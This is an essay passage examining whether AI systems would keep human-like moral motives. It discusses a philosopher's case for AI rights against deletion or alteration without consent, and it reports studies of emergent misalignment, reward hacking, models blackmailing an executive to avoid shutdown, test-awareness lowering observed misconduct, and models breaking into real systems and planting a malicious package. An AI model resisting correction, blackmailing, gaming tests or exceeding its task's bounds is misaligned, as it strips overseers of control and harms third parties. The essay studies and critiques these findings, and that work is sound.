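Sekatskaya, whose paper appeared in November 2026, thinks pessimists have overlooked the possibility that an AI would choose to keep its moral sense. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. In her example, everyone knows that this care is a product of evolution, and nobody would punish those who took the pill. She argues that people with a moral sense would still refuse it, even if they were offered a reward for taking it. They could accept that their care is an accident of biology and that they could safely get rid of it, without seeing either fact as a reason to take the pill.

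So far this is the Gandhi argument with babies as the example. Sekatskaya then asks how an agent must regard its values in order to keep them. Drawing on Frankfurt, she answers that it must identify with them wholeheartedly. They must belong to its stable character, meaning the lasting preferences and higher goals that guide how it changes. A mature person's character changes too, but mostly in ways the person can approve of given their existing values.

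She doubts that an AI could come to identify with values that its developers impose under threat of retraining or deletion. It would treat them as external constraints, pretend to accept them and look for a way around them, much as Omohundro's AI gets around its nausea. So she thinks AIs that qualify as agents must have rights. They should be free to develop their own characters, and nobody should alter them without their consent. The law should make deleting them a crime and give them ownership of their weights and of the computers they need. She would extend these rights gradually, as each side showed it could be trusted.

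Part of this relies on how a human would react. Sekatskaya opens by imagining that she wakes up and learns that her designers will destroy her unless she adopts their values, and says that "given my human psychology" she would feel anger, fear and above all mistrust. A machine might feel none of these. She also argues, without relying on feelings, that an AI whose lasting goals differ from its designers' has a reason to hide them. This is correct, but an AI that already shared its designers' goals would have nothing to hide. Threats also don't always prevent people from making a value their own. Most adults who think stealing is wrong first learned it from someone who would have punished them for stealing.

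Rights also wouldn't make an indifferent AI care about people. It could accept its legal protection and quietly prepare to take over. Sekatskaya anticipates this and argues that even such an AI might keep the peace, because many AIs would share an interest in stopping any one of them from seizing power, and a war would endanger the power stations and chip factories they all need. These reasons might well restrain an AI for years, but they rest on self-interest and would weaken as AIs learned to run the factories themselves, which she admits could eventually happen.

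Being wrong would have serious consequences, because people would have given up the ability to retrain a faulty AI. The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe already tries to prevent its designers from correcting it, and the law would support that resistance under Sekatskaya's proposal. Copying is also a problem, because if deletion is a crime, an AI that makes a million copies of itself has a million claims to electricity and computers. Sekatskaya leaves the question of how to count them to public debate.

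The Psychopathy Pill is also unusually easy to refuse, because hardly anyone wants to enjoy killing babies. A self-improving AI would be more likely to face a change that made it slightly more efficient and slightly less concerned about strangers. Accepting that change would make the next one slightly easier to accept. Identifying with its values might still help the AI resist, since people who see honesty as part of who they are sometimes refuse to tell even trivial lies. Sekatskaya says that nothing can guarantee peace between people and AIs.

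### People who change their own motives

People already alter their motives with drugs, usually without meaning to. Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues reported in 2016 that volunteers who had taken an ordinary dose of paracetamol felt less empathy for other people's pain. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease mimic the brain chemical dopamine. In a large 2010 study by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, 17% of patients who took them had a problem such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 7% of patients who did not. The patients who developed these problems had wanted relief from tremor and stiffness, but the drug also changed their other desires. They most resemble what Everitt and colleagues call the ignorant agent.

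At least one person has faced Gandhi's choice because of electrical brain stimulation. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease who was calm but confined to bed when his implanted stimulator was off, and able to move but manic when it was on. His doctors found no setting that let him move without mania. They switched the stimulator off before asking which state he preferred, so that he would not be manic when he decided. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital, which means he valued being able to move more than keeping his usual state of mind.

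The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people should look for drugs or genetic changes that would make them morally better, because modern technology allows even a few malicious people to do enormous harm. Goal preservation makes this difficult. A callous man judges a kindness pill by his present goals, and may refuse it as firmly as Gandhi refuses his pill. Volunteers would mostly be people who already cared about being good. Governments could make the treatment compulsory, but that would impose values by force, an approach Sekatskaya thinks would fail with AIs.

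Ordinary people also seem reluctant to change this part of themselves. Jason Riis and colleagues found in 2008 that young people were much less willing to take a pill to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as kindness, than to improve their memory or concentration. This fits Sekatskaya's idea of identification quite well, although the pills were hypothetical and nobody offered the participants anything in exchange for becoming less kind.

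Biology would slow a superintelligent child's attempts to change its own motives, because its brain has to fit inside a skull and can't rewrite its cells at will. But people with ordinary minds have already developed drugs and implants that affect the brain. A superintelligent teenager might design a much better drug, one that removed guilt and left everything else intact, and could be tempted to take it after a week of humiliation at school. The child's safety advantage over an AI would then last only until it could make such a drug.

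A brain emulation would have no such delay, because it is software and could edit itself as an AI can. Before removing its own guilt, it could remove the guilt from a copy of itself and ask the copy a week later how it felt. The copy would probably recommend the change, but it would be judging by its new motives, so a careful emulation would pay more attention to how the copy had treated others. The computer's owner might be less careful. If the guiltless copy worked harder and objected less, the owner could make thousands more of it, even if the original had decided to keep its guilt.

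## Whether present AI systems have acquired human moral motives

Whether an AI would keep its moral motives matters only if it has some. A language model might pick them up from human writing, without an evolutionary history of its own, although the older argument assumed that an AI would have none.

### What each stage of training could pass on

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and receives a penalty of

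−log p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a character in a story finds a wallet, and the next word is "returned". A network that gave this word a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.05 has a penalty of 3.0. Training adjusts the network to make such penalties smaller. It probably helps to represent what characters feel, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out, since a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

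But if the character is a thief, the more accurate prediction is that she keeps the money. So pretraining teaches a model to portray both kind and cruel people, and does not favor the kind ones. It also teaches the model how writers, many of them science fiction authors, expect an AI to behave.

In the second stage, post-training, developers train the network to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant. They show it examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning to reward replies that score well. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist and the assistant to a character in the novel. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model relies on what it has learned about people to decide the rest.

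Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. When asked to choose between pairs of activities, the two versions mostly agreed, but the post-trained model liked harmful and unsafe tasks less. Post-training seems to have strengthened its aversion to harm, while many of its other preferences came from human text.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step between pretraining and alignment training, in which models trained on documents about how they were supposed to behave. Identical alignment training could then produce different values in two models, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This agrees with the detached lever argument that a lesson's effect depends on the pupil, although here developers had shaped the model as well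 as the lesson.

### Knowing, imitating and being moved

Suppose a model says that a lost wallet should go back to its owner. It may simply know the norm, as many psychopaths do. It may be imitating a decent person, by working out what such a person would say and saying it. Or the owner's loss may move it, which means that the loss counts as a reason to return the wallet even when the model would get more of something else by keeping it. The argument about superintelligence is about being moved, since a mind that only knows or imitates morality might stop behaving well once it had something to gain. (Carlsmith would add that a reliable refusal to do harm could be enough, however little it resembled human concern.)

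The objection on the If Anyone Builds It website is that an AI imitating a drunk does not become drunk, so we should not infer an AI's motives from what it imitates. One reply comes from functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what it does. Drunkenness requires alcohol, but on this view a motive need not require any particular substance. If something inside a network becomes active when a person is in trouble, makes the network more likely to help and sometimes outweighs its other aims, a functionalist would call it concern for that person, even if the network felt nothing.

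The functionalist reply doesn't settle whether any model has a state that functions as care or guilt. An actor who plays a kind nurse returns to their own motives after the performance. A language model may have no private self behind its character, but a clever user or a little more training can make it switch to another character. Such a state would therefore be evidence of human-like motives if it functioned this way in many different situations, including ones where the model's usual character gives it little guidance. Good behaviour that depends on the model playing a particular character is better called a learned role.

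### Moral judgements

In the first study of a 2025 paper, the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and several language models from 2024. Some dilemmas set a person's own interest against the common good, and in these the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. In others, breaking a moral rule would produce a better result, and the models were more likely than the people to recommend doing nothing.

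A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people did not show. Such a model may answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I stay silent?", so its advice depends on the wording. The researchers found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When they compared models with and without the later training that turns them into chatbots, the biases seemed to come from that training.

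These results don't support the view that the models have either human-like motives or a well-learned role. A model gives up nothing by answering generously, so its answers can't show what it would sacrifice for anyone. A person who cared about the colleague or the victim also wouldn't reverse their advice because the question was worded differently. The answers clearly reflected a good deal of moral knowledge, but also a bias toward answering "no". Newer models may not have this bias, but better answers on a questionnaire would still be evidence of moral knowledge rather than motive.

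### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

Researchers can look for motives more directly by changing something inside a model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with emotions. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. They recorded the network's internal activity during the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the patterns changed with the dose even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

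The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns artificially. In one experiment the model chose between 64 activities, two at a time. Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players, summarised its choices. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to cheat elderly people out of their savings scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a lead of d points should win a fraction

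1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons. A gain of 212 points would therefore raise an activity from winning half of its comparisons against an equal rival to winning about 77%. The "hostile" pattern lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce the same activity's wins to about 15%.

Another experiment used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The model could admit this or write code that passed the tests without doing what the user wanted, which is called reward hacking. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers weakened the "desperate" pattern and about 70% when they strengthened it. The "calm" pattern had the opposite effect. With the "desperate" pattern strengthened, the model often cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so a model's tone can be a poor guide to what is driving its behavior.

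The "loving" pattern comes closest to a protective motive, and its effects were mixed. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally replied that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the "loving" pattern strengthened, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint more hopeful scenes. Weakening the pattern made it harsher but more willing to disagree. Something like affection can therefore make an AI less safe for the person it is talking to. *If Anyone Builds It* cites ChatGPT leading mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis as a sign that AIs will end up with values unlike ours. But affectionate people also humour their friends' delusions, so this failure does not show that an AI's motives are alien.

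These experiments are the best evidence that present models contain anything that functions as a motive. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for the parts of a network that produce emotional expression. It used input texts without any emotion words, so that the researchers would not mistake a reaction to those words for the mechanism itself.

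But the resemblance to human emotion is limited. The patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found represent the feelings of the user and of fictional characters as readily as those of the assistant. They follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke. The model also has no body, and it lacks the kind of inherited circuit that Byrnes describes as making another person's pain unpleasant. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, says it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

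So the results mostly support the view that the model has learned a role, though one that uses human-like parts. Sofroniew and colleagues warn against dismissing this as "just" playing a character, because the model does all its work as that character. The user still gets bad code if the character becomes desperate and cheats.

### Bad lessons that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed how easily a model's character can change. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant put security holes into a user's program without mentioning them. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. When the researchers then asked the model a selection of open questions on unrelated subjects, about 20% of its answers were malicious. In some, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. When training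 on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general, the effect is called emergent misalignment.

A further experiment suggests why this happens. Another copy of the model was trained on the same insecure code, but this time the users had asked for it to teach a computer security class. That copy did not become malicious, so the difference must lie in what the code implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably a bad person in other ways, and a network trained on millions of stories can make that inference.

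Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that helped control whether training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made the model misbehave more widely. The pattern was most active on the words of morally dubious characters, and strengthening it could make the model malicious. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to reverse the wider misbehaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic saw bad behaviour spread in a similar way when models learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how they were scored, on realistic programming tasks. Those models also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged research, without being trained to do either.

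All this fits a learned role much better than it fits human-like motives. Few programmers would begin to praise tyranny after a few weeks of writing bad code, because their feelings about other people don't depend on what their latest work implies about them. The result is also encouraging, because if a model infers a whole character from a few bad acts, it might infer a good character from the right good ones.

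### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested models from several companies by having them handle email in fictional offices. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from every developer tested sometimes tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in Claude's safety training were mostly to blame for the bad behaviour. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, with no tasks in which the model acted by itself. They think Claude treated unfamiliar scenarios as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one version of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A person's conscience doesn't normally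 depend on their name, so this is strong evidence that much of the good behaviour was tied to the role of Claude.

Researchers tested whether a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical in similar situations, which reduced misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant explain its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

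Training Claude to give advice produced the more surprising result. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and Claude helped them think it through. Claude only gave advice and never faced the dilemma itself. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice on situations like the tests, and did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour. The quality of the reasons was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no special training.

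In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and made-up stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers hoped that the model would generalise as a person with a healthy mind might. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The method is fairly close to the model raising that Aydin and colleagues proposed, and the results suggest that stories can do more than make a model better at predicting stories.

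After training on advice, one model in the scenario set in Kyle's office considered five options and accepted the shutdown. Its reasons included Kyle's privacy and the wrongness of threats. These reasons, or whatever produced them, appear to have affected what it did. The model also applied them to its own actions after learning to advise others, as someone with a conscience would. This is some evidence for human-like motives, and the best that training experiments have produced.

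But the same model reasoned at length about what a trustworthy AI would do and the need to show that it deserved trust. A model could learn to think like this as part of a role. Kutasov and colleagues also found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods. The training may also have made models quicker to see Kyle's office as a test of their ethics rather than the start of a thriller. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to have shown how their methods work, or that the methods will keep working in much more capable models.

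### Break-ins during security tests

By late 2025 some researchers thought that present models compared well with people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), imagined choosing between the values that an older model, Claude 3 Opus, and an average human would each have after learning more and thinking for longer. He found it a close call and would probably pick Claude. He made this judgement despite remaining very worried about future AIs, but it rests mostly on how a model talks and behaves in situations where it can't do much harm.

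In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had done real harm. The company had given the models hacking exercises with fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. They had access because of a configuration error, and they broke into real computer systems.

The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which decided to put a malicious program in PyPI, a public library from which most Python software is installed. It spent hours trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems eventually installed its program. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that all of this was a simulation.

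Anthropic tested whether the model could have known that its target was real. Its researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one item at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the items probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead.

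The model did have limits. When a message told it outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet, it never uploaded the program by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then.

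Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on.

Anthropic called this behaviour reckless and found no sign of hostility. The models pursued only the task they had been given, never worked with other AIs and did not try to hide what they had done. This is evidence against the idea that these models were secretly planning to harm people. It is little evidence of human-like moral motives, because concern for the owners of the computers should have led the models to check more carefully before attacking. Mythos 5 explained away the evidence as people often do when they want to finish something dangerous, but that similarity doesn't show a motive to protect anyone. The behaviour looks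 most like the learned role of a determined contestant in a hacking competition, with a rule against attacking real targets that the model applied only when it could not avoid noticing that a target was real.

Anthropic had been using the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, so the break-ins are a harder test of those methods than another fictional office scenario would be. In December 2026, the company's own interpretability researchers wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* also found that practising on situations like the tests did little for behaviour elsewhere. Training on advice and reasons therefore seems to be an exception to this pattern. Good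 behaviour that appears only in certain contexts is evidence that a model has learned a collection of habits, or at best a role with gaps in it. People's care for others is also uneven, as the earlier evidence about out-groups shows, but they don't usually stop caring when they move from conversation to office work.

### What a test can show when the model suspects one

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed Kyle 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test and 55.1% of the time when it said the situation was real.

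Suppose that these rates reflect how the model behaves under each belief, and that it recognises a fraction t of all tests. Researchers would then observe a blackmail rate, in per cent, of

6.5t + 55.1(1 − t)

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the observed rate would be about 11%, although the rate in real situations would be 55%. A safety measure that made tests easier to recognise would lower the observed rate without making anyone safer.

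The belief might not be the cause, however. A model that has already decided on blackmail may adopt whatever view of the situation justifies it, much as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Models in the blackmail tests behaved better when they thought the situation was artificial, but models in the hacking exercises treated the claim that everything was simulated as permission to attack. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about drawing conclusions about their behaviour in the real world.

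Researchers have tried to get around the problem by reducing a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team suppressed the internal patterns that represent being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising them as tests. This method works only if the researchers have found all the relevant patterns. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to detect suspicion. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so a newer model may be more able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

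Unobserved behaviour is the best evidence of a moral motive in people, because someone who behaves well for the victim's sake will do so whether or not an examiner is watching, while someone who has only learned what examiners want will not. Researchers can hide their tests from a model, but they can't give it real power over humanity to see what it does. An AI that had such power might realise that nobody could examine it any more. It might also decide, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet, that none of the people it was about to harm were real.
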